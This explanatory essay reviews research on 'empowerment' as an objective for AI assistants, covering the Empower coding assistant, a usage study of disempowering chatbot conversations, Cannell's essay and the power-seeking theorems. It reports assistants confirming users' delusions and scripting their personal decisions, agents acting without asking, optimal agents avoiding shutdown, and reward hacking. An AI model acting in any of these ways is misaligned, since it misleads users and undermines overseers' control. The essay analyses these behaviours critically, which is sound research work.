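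The argument holds only if the language model's probabilities match the programmer's and a single observation can stand in for an average. Entropy is the average of −log₂ P over everything she might have written, but the program contains only what she did write. Suppose nine programmers in ten would write one thing at some point and the tenth would write another. The entropy is 0.47 bits whichever choice a programmer makes, but the rule's estimate is 0.15 bits for the common choice and 3.32 bits for the rare one. With η = 0.32, only the common choice passes, so the assistant learns to write it. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate rough but say that it works well in practice.

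The inequality is also only an upper bound, so it shows that predictable text has little influence, but unpredictable text may have a lot or a little. But in the paper's own model of the task, the later state is the program text, which still contains what the programmer typed. Seeing that text leaves no uncertainty about the token, so the mutual information equals the entropy. The choice of a variable's name therefore counts for as much as the choice of algorithm if both are equally hard to guess.

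Finally, the bound covers only the text the assistant takes over. Ellis and colleagues expect the programmer to reach her next real decision sooner, which is plausible, but the rule doesn't measure how much influence she has once she gets there.

### Predictable choices that matter

The case for Empower therefore depends on predictable text being unimportant, which is often true in code. Closing brackets, import lines and loop headers follow from decisions the programmer has already made.

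One problem in the study with people shows how the method can fail. The task was to write a program that moves a player around a grid and ends the game if the player steps into lava. The problem numbers rows and columns from 1, but Python numbers list entries from 0, so the program has to look up `grid[r-1][c-1]` unless the programmer has already adjusted the numbers. The more common expression, `grid[r][c]`, checks the wrong square. Ellis and colleagues didn't give the problem statements to the model that judges likelihood, so its judgments couldn't account for which numbering a problem used. A completion that looks obvious from the code alone may therefore be wrong.

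Outside code, people predictably click "agree" on contracts and leave default settings alone. Both can have serious consequences, and an assistant that acted for people in these cases would most harm those who wanted to choose differently. Conversely, the digits of a serial number are almost impossible to predict, but the person copying them isn't deciding anything.

How predictable a text is also depends on the model. A stronger model, or one that knows more about a particular user, can predict more of her text, so with the same threshold it will write more of it, even though her decisions matter to her as much as before. A model that predicted her perfectly would leave her nothing to write. The same difficulty arises with the woman who always takes the lift to the third floor. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, as published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes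 the training text as what the model is confident "every human would write". That is a better standard than what this user would probably write, because a choice that everyone makes is less likely to be a personal one. But the threshold measures only probability, so a model that knows its user well will also write text that she would probably write but others wouldn't.

### Simulated programmers

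Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a language model playing the programmer. For training data, they had the same model write one solution to each of 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, and they kept the solutions that failed. The method is meant for human-written text, but this training used only the model's solutions.

The experiment used 554 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection. In each of up to 50 rounds, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to 10 tokens of its own. The table shows the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test, with Google's Gemma-3-27B as the programmer.

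| Assistant model | Empower | Trained on the next 10 tokens | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Untrained, at most 10 tokens | Untrained, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 8.6% |

Empower did best with all three assistants, by margins much larger than the standard errors of one to two percentage points. The most informative comparison is with assistants trained on a fixed number of tokens, which learned from the same programs and differed only in where they stopped. Their worse results show that choosing the stopping point by likelihood helped.

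The results were more mixed when a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer. Empower still had the highest pass rate each time, but with Qwen3-8B it led an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens by only 2 percentage points (21.8% to 19.8%), about the size of the standard error. The programmer also accepted more of that untrained assistant's suggestions with all three models, though Ellis and colleagues point out that short suggestions are easy to accept whether or not they help.

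They therefore also report a score that counts effort. A failed program scores 0, and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A correct program scores 0.88 if the programmer read 300 tokens and wrote 200 to produce it. Empower also ranked first on this score, but the weights for reading and writing are the researchers' own estimate of how tiring each is.

The 2025 abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline, but the paper's tables don't support this figure. The gain over fixed-length training, averaged over the three assistants, is about 90% to 120%, depending on the length and the simulated programmer. The largest gain for any single assistant is 191%. The abstract of the ICML version omits the number.

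The tables also have no row for the programmer working alone. The assistants were much smaller models than the programmers they helped, so their suggestions may often have made things worse, and Empower may have scored best partly because it did the least harm. The results therefore show that Empower is better than other ways of training a small assistant, but not that the programmer did better with it than alone.

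### Eighteen people

The user study compared Empower with an untrained Llama-3.1-8B limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Ellis and colleagues chose these two assistants after people in a pilot tended to prefer them. Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, first for up to 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

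| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% | 0.240 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 | – |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | – |

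The 78% is 14 of 18 people. The p-value matches a one-sided test, which can detect only a preference for Empower. A two-sided test gives 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 94%. This is reasonable evidence that most programmers would prefer Empower to this alternative, but the size of the majority is very uncertain.

The 31% rise in acceptance is relative. The absolute rise is less than two percentage points, and participants rejected more than 90% of suggestions from both assistants. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, participants accepted fewer overall, roughly 17 per person compared with 21. The very small p-value is about what a test would give if it treated all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. Only 18 people judged them, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks. Participants deleted less text from the Empower suggestions they accepted,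 but Empower's suggestions were only about half as long. If the accepted suggestions had typical lengths, participants deleted a larger share of Empower's text, about 22% compared with 16%.

Empower made fewer and shorter suggestions than the untrained assistant, and it also ended them at different points. People may have liked having fewer and shorter suggestions, rather than where the suggestions ended. A comparison with an assistant trained on suggestions of the same average length would have separated these explanations, as the fixed-length baselines did in the simulations. Participants had also worked on the same problem alone before trying the assistants, so many must have known what they wanted to write. Someone without a plan might prefer more help.

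The study also used a higher threshold than the simulations, η = 4 instead of η = 0.32, because people in the pilot preferred it. With η = 4, the training text includes stretches to which the model gave a total probability of only a little over one in sixteen, which many people would not write. People seem to have wanted an assistant that guesses more than the theory recommends.

Ellis and colleagues report preferences, acceptance and deletions, but not whether participants solved their problems or felt more in control. They say the main limitation of their work is its focus on competitive programming, which differs from everyday code in style and difficulty.

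### From finishing lines to doing tasks

Many programmers no longer accept or reject code one line at a time. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers there mostly give directions and review the results. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the share is lower elsewhere. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a *Science* study that found AI had written about 29% of the US Python functions it examined on the code-sharing site GitHub.

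Anthropic's research on coding agents used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them to the person or to Claude. This is better evidence of who made the decisions than the share of code each wrote. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

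These people divide the work by level, whereas Empower aims to divide it by how predictable it is. The two divisions can look similar, but an agent that receives a one-sentence request makes many execution decisions that nobody could have predicted from the sentence. It may choose, for example, what the program does with missing data or which outside service receives a customer's details.

Empower's rule can't be extended to agents that carry out long tasks, either. If each token has a probability of 0.98, a 5,000-token program has a cumulative likelihood of about 10⁻⁴⁴. Any threshold strict enough to stop an assistant at a doubtful line would therefore stop an agent long before it finished a task.

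A version for agents would have to predict decisions instead of tokens. The agent would continue when it was nearly certain what the person would choose, and stop when it wasn't. Ellis and colleagues suggest but haven't tested a similar assistant, which would act automatically when the person would predictably have taken the same action. The agent would need to treat two pieces of code with the same effect as one option, or it would find uncertainty everywhere.

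It would also need some measure of consequences. In a text editor, a wrong guess does the programmer little harm, because she sees the suggestion before it takes effect and can dismiss it with a key. An agent may delete a folder before she looks. Even if nine people in ten would delete that folder, the agent needs to ask first, because the tenth would want to keep it. Anthropic also warns that people may become unable to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Without that review, a person could miss decisions that the agent should have left to her.

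### What people hand over in conversation

Empower is based on the assumption that people want to make their own decisions, but outside programming, some people ask an assistant to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Most of the research team worked at Anthropic or with people there, and the team used Anthropic's models to rate the conversations.

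They define disempowerment differently from the information-theoretic work. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when that isn't her real view, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

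Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning features of a conversation that make it more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations where disempowerment was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". The rates for severe cases below come from Anthropic's published summary.

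| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms delusional beliefs or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

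Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. If people had 100 million conversations a day, the rate for severe reality distortion would mean about 76,000 cases each day.

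These numbers are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe signs.

Reality distortion most often occurred when the assistant agreed with what the user already believed. Some users described being watched or persecuted, the assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and their stories became more elaborate. In the action category, the assistant most often supplied complete scripts, such as messages to a romantic partner with instructions on when to send them. Users usually asked for such responses and seldom objected to them.

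Some conversations contained evidence that harm had followed. In 0.048% of them, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some then ended relationships or confronted people. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values, and some wrote afterwards that a message they had sent "wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

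Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. The share fell below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted against her values or adopted a judgement that wasn't hers. It stayed above average when she had adopted a false belief, presumably because she didn't know it was false.

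This suggests that user ratings are a poor way to detect the problem, at least for false beliefs. It doesn't prove that people prefer to be disempowered, because each rating covers a whole conversation, people who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Among the rated conversations, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the assistant, its users, or the group of people who leave ratings had changed.

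Many developers train assistants with a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people would like best. Sharma and colleagues tested one that had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 artificial prompts they had selected to provoke disempowering replies. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each prompt barely changed how often the replies were disempowering.

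### Influence and judgement

The two ideas of disempowerment can conflict in either direction. Suppose a woman ends her marriage because an assistant has persuaded her that her husband is spying on her. Her action has a large and reliable effect on her life, so it is influence as measured by mutual information, whether or not her belief is true. This also leaves room for a machine to manipulate beliefs. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, she is disempowered even though she has lost none of her abilities.

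A prisoner, on the other hand, has few options and therefore little empowerment in the 2005 sense. But if he sees his situation accurately and acts on his own values within it, he isn't situationally disempowered. An assistant that only protected people's judgement would have no reason to give him more options.

Empower's rule would help with some of the patterns in the usage study if it were applied to conversation. The wording of a message to an estranged brother is hard to predict, so an assistant trained this way would tend to stop and leave the user to write it. Reality distortion is harder to address with this rule, because when someone has spent 30 messages building a story about being followed, the most predictable continuation is probably more of the same story. The rule has no term for truth, and this person needs a reply she doesn't expect.

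The usage study also limits what can be concluded from Empower's own results. Ellis and colleagues measured whether people liked the assistant and accepted its suggestions, but users in the usage study gave above-average ratings to the conversations that put their judgement most at risk. This matters less for code, because tests show whether a program works, and software conversations had among the lowest rates of disempowerment potential. No such test exists for advice about a marriage or an illness, so a similar study of an assistant for personal advice would have to ask people again later, after they had lived with the results.

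Sharma and colleagues would not want an assistant to put empowerment first in every conversation. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, in some cases because of abuse or suicidal thoughts. They argue that in an acute crisis the user's immediate safety should come first, because an assistant focused on preserving her choices could delay the help she needs.

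## When having more options is not what people want

Even outside a crisis, giving people more options can be a mistake. People spend their savings, make promises and settle down, and each of these leaves them with fewer options. Anyone who proposes human empowerment as an objective has to explain why an AI should keep widening options that people often want to use up. The most ambitious defence of the objective is Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Cannell, an independent writer on AI and neuroscience, argued that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us."

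### Why almost any goal calls for power

Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same means. A woman who wants to cure a disease and one who wants to write operas both do better with health, money, knowledge and allies. The more distant the goal, the less the first steps depend on what it is. Someone whose opera opens next month needs an orchestra now, but someone who hopes to write one in thirty years mostly needs to stay healthy and keep learning, as does someone who hopes to cure a disease by then. An AI that increases what people can bring about would therefore help with their long-term aims, whatever those turn out to be.

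Human values also change, and errors in a model of them grow as the model looks further ahead. An AI that accounts for this uncertainty has to prepare for many possible future goals. Cannell argues that, for a wide class of goals, this is equivalent to maximizing empowerment. This may be the best part of his case, because it only requires people to be unsure what they will want later, not to care about power for its own sake.

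He also thinks that human nature already works roughly this way. People reproduce decades after birth, by his estimate about 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms, which is too far ahead for any brain to plan. So evolution gave people shorter-term aims that tend to increase their power, such as curiosity, social status and much of what they call fun. His main exceptions are sex and the love that ties people to family and allies.

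The last part of the argument is about engineering. A selfish AI would predict possible futures, find itself in them and estimate how much it could influence what happens. An altruistic one would do the same for people. Since the two share nearly all their machinery, an obstacle that made the altruistic AI impossible would usually stop the selfish one as well. Cannell admits that both would begin by gathering knowledge and resources, so people couldn't tell them apart by what they said or did, at least early on.

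### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The formal support for instrumental convergence comes mainly from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they represent each goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a value. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

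Here V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect from s onwards, and γ is the discount, as before. The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, and one that can settle in any of eight has 8/9, because the best reward tends to be higher when there are more to choose from.

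This differs from empowerment, which contains no rewards. Turner and colleagues say their measure also gives sensible answers in some situations where empowerment does not. Their theorems therefore support Cannell's general idea, but they aren't about empowerment as measured in bits.

The main theorem can be illustrated with an agent that can shut down for good (A) or stay on and then settle in B or C. If the three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. In four of these, B or C gets the 3, so staying on is best. The general proof also works by rearranging rewards. If a reward function favours the smaller set of end states, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that favours the larger set, so at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as the smaller. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man with its usual moves but arbitrary rewards.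 Most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, because death leads to a single final screen while survival leaves thousands of outcomes possible.

The conditions are strict. The world must have a finite number of states, and the agent must see which one it is in and behave optimally. The larger set of outcomes must contain a copy of the smaller one. The main theorem also covers only agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time, so nothing temporary matters to them. "Most" means most reshufflings, counted equally, but real goals aren't random. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they acknowledge each of these limits.

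Other researchers doubt that the theorems go far enough. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that the theorems assume an agent adds up rewards from separate moments. That doesn't easily describe a person who cares about keeping her word, or about how her life goes as a whole. The paper proposes more general definitions and still finds that power, in several senses, is useful for many goals, though to different degrees. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish a version of the thesis strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens human survival. Cannell also needs a strong version, because he wants an AI to rely on convergence instead of learning what people value.

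More power isn't always better for most goals, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of the reward functions, and the second for two thirds. Power is an average over goals, so an action that is far better for a few goals and slightly worse for the rest can lead to more power, even though most agents should avoid it.

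The theorems also pose a problem for an assistant that protects options, because they imply that agents with most goals keep their options open for a while so that they can use one later. Suppose an agent can wait at a junction forever or go to one of eight permanent destinations. If each of these nine outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, waiting forever is best only one time in nine. Turner and colleagues make the same point about a robot in the middle of a room, which would not idle there indefinitely under most goals.

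### Saving without spending

In the discussion of Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI safety, objected to an AI that always maximizes a person's future options. He said it would oppose his using his power for anything, because that might use the power up, and would prefer him to want only power. He compared human goals to rivers that start in different places and all run into the same ocean, where nobody can tell which river the water came from.

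Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, compared two plans. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to a person on Tuesday. Or it could spend Monday making her hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday she gathers more by herself. Byrnes could not see how the formula would favour the first plan. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to create wealth directly than to change them, and that the AI must preserve the identity of whoever it empowers. The first answer depends on which plan is more efficient. Steiner replied to the second that a powerful search would treat identity as a constraint and look for the most power-hungry version of her who still counted as the same person.

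Cannell also argued that much spending only converts one kind of power into another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social ties, and a tourist who pays for a submarine trip comes back with knowledge and a good story. He accepted that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception. But someone could describe almost any sacrifice as a conversion. Unless designers can measure social and financial power on the same scale, they can't check whether the tourist gained more than she lost.

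His more important answer is that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value, beyond some reasonable cutoff. This concession explains the "almost" in the title. For the short term, he wrote, the AI should learn people's values in the ordinary way, which he expects to be much easier than learning what they will value in the distant future.

That is plausible for a meal, because the person can say the same evening whether she liked it. But short-term feedback can also mislead, as suggested by the high ratings Claude users gave to conversations that put their judgement at risk. The concession also brings back the problem of inferring a person's goals for everything before the cutoff, which could be most of what she cares about. If she gives each year 97% as much weight as the one before, the first ten years carry about 26% of the total weight. At 90%, they carry about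 65%.

Someone also has to choose the cutoff. One of Cannell's readers pointed out that if it is too near, the AI is short-sighted, and if it is too far away, the AI never lets people spend their money. Cannell has suggested a fixed date as a possible solution. For example, the AI would maximize what people can do in 2048, and its objective would not depend on how they use that power in 2049. This would eventually end the hoarding, but until then the AI would still have a reason to discourage spending and to change people in ways that raised its score on that date.

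### A junction of eight paths

An invented example shows the effect of the horizon. A woman stands at a junction of eight paths that lead to different places, and she can't turn back once she sets out. Not counting the option of waiting, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment at the junction and none once she is on a path. The assistant can't close the paths without taking away her 3 bits, but it can ask her to wait a little longer. Suppose she always agrees.

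The assistant adds up her one-step empowerment over time with a discount factor of γ, scaled so that a constant 3 bits gives a score of 3. If each path leads to a place she can never leave, waiting scores 3 and leaving scores 0 for any value of γ, so the assistant always asks her to wait.

Now suppose each path runs for ten steps without branching and then reaches a town with 64 places to go, which gives her 6 bits at every later step. Leaving now scores 6 × γ¹⁰.

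| Discount γ | Score for waiting | Score for leaving | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.00 | 2.09 | Asks her to wait |
| 0.95 | 3.00 | 3.59 | Lets her go |
| 0.99 | 3.00 | 5.43 | Lets her go |

The change comes at a γ of about 0.93. Cannell describes a similar effect of the horizon on the helper built by Franzmeyer and colleagues, which blocked another agent's path when its horizon was short and stepped aside when it was longer. Cannell also argues that the copilot that hovered instead of landing would land if it looked far enough ahead, provided the craft had limited fuel and its pilot could live for years after landing.

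A longer horizon helps only if the choice leads to more options, and it doesn't make the assistant neutral about where she goes. Suppose one of the eight paths leads to the town and the rest are dead ends. With γ = 0.99, the path to the town scores 5.43, waiting scores 3, and each dead end scores 0. The assistant then has a reason to send her to the town, and to keep her at the junction if she wants to take a different path.

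If all the paths are dead ends, the assistant will let her leave only if its objective includes something besides empowerment. Following Du and colleagues, suppose the assistant also gets 100 points when she reaches the place she wants, and multiplies her empowerment by a weight c. For simplicity, let her arrive at once. With γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worth 3c / 0.01, or 300c, so the assistant lets her go if c is below 1/3. With γ = 0.999, waiting is worth 3,000c, so c must be below 1/30. A longer horizon therefore makes it harder for her to leave, although it had the opposite effect when a town lay ahead.

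The 100 points also require the assistant to know something about her wishes. It may not need to know why she prefers a path if it can recognize that she has made up her mind. A reader of Cannell's essay suggested a system that protects options until it detects that a person has committed to a goal, then helps with that goal, though he expected this to cause new problems. The system would have to distinguish a decision from an impulse or a slip, which is a smaller task than learning all her values but still requires judging what is in her mind.

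### Pleasure, pain and other people

The woman at the junction at least wants something her options can get her. Byrnes objected that people also want to have fun and not to suffer, as ends in themselves. An AI that pursued only their empowerment would have different goals for them than they have for themselves.

If a toothache doesn't stop someone from doing anything, it doesn't lower her empowerment, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment has no reason to relieve it. A general anaesthetic would remove all her options for an hour. The assistant would accept it if the operation preserved her abilities for later, but not if the operation only spared her an afternoon of pain.

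Cannell replied that much of what people find fun helps them gain skills and influence, so an AI that empowered them would have little reason to abolish it. He granted that full optimization "may eventually change us or strip away some of our human values", but not the majority of them. He thought the values at risk were those most likely to drift anyway. Byrnes thought these were the values that determine whether the future is worth having, and he wanted any change in them to preserve something of the originals.

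The evolutionary story doesn't settle this dispute. People may like sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but someone who loves cake wouldn't accept the same calories through a tube. Cannell counts status and other pleasant things as forms of empowerment, but Steiner argued that people want them for other reasons and then notice that they are more empowering than their opposites. Friendship may give a person more options than isolation, but that doesn't make it the best source of options, and an AI that searched for the best one might find something that nobody enjoys.

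People also give up options for one another. A mother who donates a kidney to her son slightly reduces what she can do for the rest of her life, and an assistant that served only her empowerment would advise against it. Cannell agrees that maximizing the power of a single person could be "a tragic failure". He proposes that the AI empower humanity, or agents in general, but leaves open how to combine their scores. Under a combined score, the son's gain could outweigh his mother's loss. But the result would be the same if he were a stranger to her, so the calculation would still leave out her reason for giving the kidney.

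### Someone who wants no more options

The sharpest disagreement was about a person who wants to die. A reader with the pseudonym JenniferRM imagined deciding, after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, that she'd had enough. She asked how an AI that existed to empower her would respond. Her death would permanently reduce her empowerment to zero, so the AI would have as strong a reason to prevent it as it could have to do anything.

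Cannell agreed that an AI devoted to her alone would never want her to give up. He added that by then she might be so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered, and that an AI serving everyone might accept one person's death because that would hardly change the total. Neither point satisfied her. She wrote that if she had to overpower the AI or bargain with it, its designers had failed. The AI would also resist any smaller reduction in her power, since it would prefer the maximum to anything less.

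Cannell then defended the result. He imagined Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray causes a tumour in his brain. Before the accident, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent it, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. Cannell believes that most people who want to die would instead choose a cure for their suffering if one were available and they believed it would work. He concluded that any AI with the right values would prevent suicide, and that an AI that maximizes empowerment passes the test because it would do the same.

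This is a good argument about Bob, and about many people in a crisis whose wish to die would pass with treatment. It doesn't cover a patient with an incurable illness who has held the same view for years, and another reader pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. The argument also depends on what Bob preferred before the accident and would prefer after a cure. An AI that maximized his options would have stopped him whatever he preferred, so its agreement with Cannell here is little evidence that it would be right in other cases.

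### Counting options and valuing them

Economists had argued about much the same problem before anyone applied it to machines. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked in 1990 how to rank menus of options by the freedom of choice they offer. They proposed three axioms:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none allows a choice.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
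3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more.

They proved that the only consistent ranking satisfying all three axioms is by number of options. For menus of two, the proof starts with {tea} and {milk}, which offer equal freedom by the first axiom. By the third axiom, adding coffee to both keeps them equal, so {tea, coffee} and {milk, coffee} offer equal freedom. In the same way, {coffee} and {juice} offer equal freedom, so adding milk to both shows that {milk, coffee} and {milk, juice} do too. Therefore {tea, coffee} and {milk, juice} offer equal freedom, and repeating such steps extends the proof to menus of any size.

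In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks situations the same way, so an assistant that maximizes it implicitly follows all three axioms.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that three options a person considers terrible do not give her as much freedom as three she considers excellent. A patient who can choose among three useless treatments has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment, and so does one who can choose among three that work. An assistant that maximized only empowerment would have no reason to replace the useless treatments with effective ones, unless a cure gave the patient more options later.

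Pattanaik and Xu were uneasy about their own result because of the third axiom. Suppose one traveller can go only by train and another only by blue car. Also offering each of them a red car seems to give the first a real choice and the second almost none, but each now has two options, so counting rates them equally. Empowerment can avoid this if the designers decide that the two cars lead to the same state. But they have to treat the cars as either identical or fully different, while most people would say they are similar.

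One repair is to weight options by how much the person values them. But if only her favourite option counts, a government could ban every other one without reducing her freedom by this measure. In later work, Pattanaik and Xu considered the preferences that a reasonable person might have, which excludes the useless treatments but keeps options that this patient happens not to want. The power measure of Turner and colleagues can do something similar, because its value depends on which goals the designers consider likely. Both approaches require somebody to judge which goals are reasonable or likely, so an assistant that was supposed to work without knowing what people value would have to start from that judgement.

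### Binding oneself in advance

People sometimes ask for fewer options. In Homer's story, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A gambler might likewise ask an assistant to lock her savings for a year.

If locking the account only limits what she can do, it can't increase her empowerment, measured as channel capacity over that year. With the account open, she could still leave the money alone, so every outcome possible with the lock is also possible without it. Capacity doesn't depend on how she actually behaves, so it doesn't matter that she would probably gamble.

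Cannell has argued that giving up future access to an addictive drug can increase a person's empowerment, because addiction is so disempowering. That works if the assistant predicts what she is likely to do and averages her empowerment over the situations she could end up in. Suppose she has 3 bits of empowerment this year if the account is open and 2 if it is locked. With the account open, there is a 60% chance that she gambles and has 1 bit in each later year. Otherwise she has 3. Her expected empowerment is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 bits in each later year, compared with 3 if the account is locked. Locking it lowers her empowerment by 1 bit this year and raises it by an expected 1.2 bits in each later year. The assistant would therefore grant her request if it looked two years ahead, but not if it looked only one year ahead.

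This assistant needs a model of her weaknesses, which can be as wrong as a model of her goals. It would also have a reason to lock the account even if she hadn't asked. If she asks for the money back one evening, it has two conflicting requests from her. Its score might favour either one, but the score doesn't depend on which request she would stand by.

Other commitments work by changing what other people do. A bank lends someone the money for a house because she gives up the right to keep it if she stops paying. She loses that option but can now live in the house, so even the simple calculation may favour the mortgage. The discussion of Cannell's essay includes the example of a protester who has herself tied to a tree. She can't walk away, but she may gain some influence over whether anyone cuts the tree down.

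Many vows do not lead to more options later. Someone who enters a monastery for life, or promises to care for a sick friend, may expect to have permanently fewer options and still want this. The commitment is part of what she values, and an assistant that kept a way out open for her would change it.

### Whether neutrality avoids paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone against her will for her own good. An assistant that makes no judgment about what is good for people seems unlikely to do this, which is one attraction of leaving goals out of the reward. The assistant isn't supposed to favor someone choosing opera over medicine or a city over a village.

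People with more options can make worse mistakes. Cannell accepts that a perfect empowering AI could lead to a worse future than an AI that knew what was best, because people might misuse the power it gave them. He doesn't consider this very bad, partly because empowering people would include helping them foresee the results of their actions. A separate problem is that people who make mistakes may not be better off with more options.

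Cannell gives a different answer for small children. A toddler may want the fence at the top of the stairs removed because she doesn't understand why it is there. Cannell thinks the AI should calculate her empowerment using its own, better model of the world, in which a fall could kill or disable her. By that calculation, the fence increases her empowerment. Most parents would agree. But an AI that knew much more than any adult could apply the same reasoning to everyone, and the measure doesn't specify an age at which it should stop.

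A 30-year-old climber plans a day on a mountain with a one in a thousand chance of death. If she would otherwise live another 50 years with about the same empowerment throughout, the expected loss is a thousandth of that, or about 18 days of empowerment. The view from the top adds nothing to her empowerment, so an assistant maximizing it over a long horizon would try to keep her at home. She may think the risk well worth taking, but the assistant gives her future options more weight than she does.

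The designers also bring in values when they decide which outcomes count as different. A choice among 64 colours for the kitchen wall counts as 6 bits, and a choice about whether to have an operation counts as 1. If the assistant treats every colour as a different outcome, its objective favours protecting the choice of colour over the choice about the operation. If it groups the colours together, somebody has decided that the differences between them don't matter much. That decision is a judgement about what is important in a person's life, even though almost everyone would agree with it.

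JenniferRM proposed adding a simple rule that the AI should offer to empower people and act only with their permission. This would let the climber go to her mountain and the gambler keep her account open. The rule gets these cases right because it respects people's decisions, however many options they leave, and it could equally limit an AI with a different objective. It would also forbid the fence if the toddler objected, so the designers would still have to decide whose refusal counts.

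## Ways to raise the measure without giving people control

Even someone who wants as much control as possible may not get it from an assistant that maximizes her empowerment. The assistant calculates empowerment as a number, using a model of her actions, senses and surroundings. It may find a way to raise that number that leaves her with no more control than before, or with less. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a program scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

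The copilot that hovered instead of landing came close to this, although it kept the craft easy to steer. Most other examples are arguments about what a capable assistant would do, and assistants have had little opportunity to do it in the experiments so far.

### Keystrokes and careers

Suppose an assistant installs a program that records everything a woman types and shows it back to her. If the keyboard has 100 keys and the program makes no errors, each keystroke carries log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. In 150 keystrokes, or about half a minute of typing, she can produce any of 10³⁰⁰ different texts. Her actions can carry about 997 bits into what she later perceives, compared with about 10 bits for a free choice among 1,000 careers.

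The example is invented, but the numbers follow from the 2005 definition of empowerment. That definition counts the outcomes she can bring about and tell apart, so two texts that differ by one letter are as distinct as a career in medicine and a career at sea. The logarithm doesn't solve the problem, because the bits from independent choices add up. If the assistant took away her choice of career, it could make up the loss by recording two more keystrokes. A longer horizon gives her time to change careers, but also to type millions more letters.

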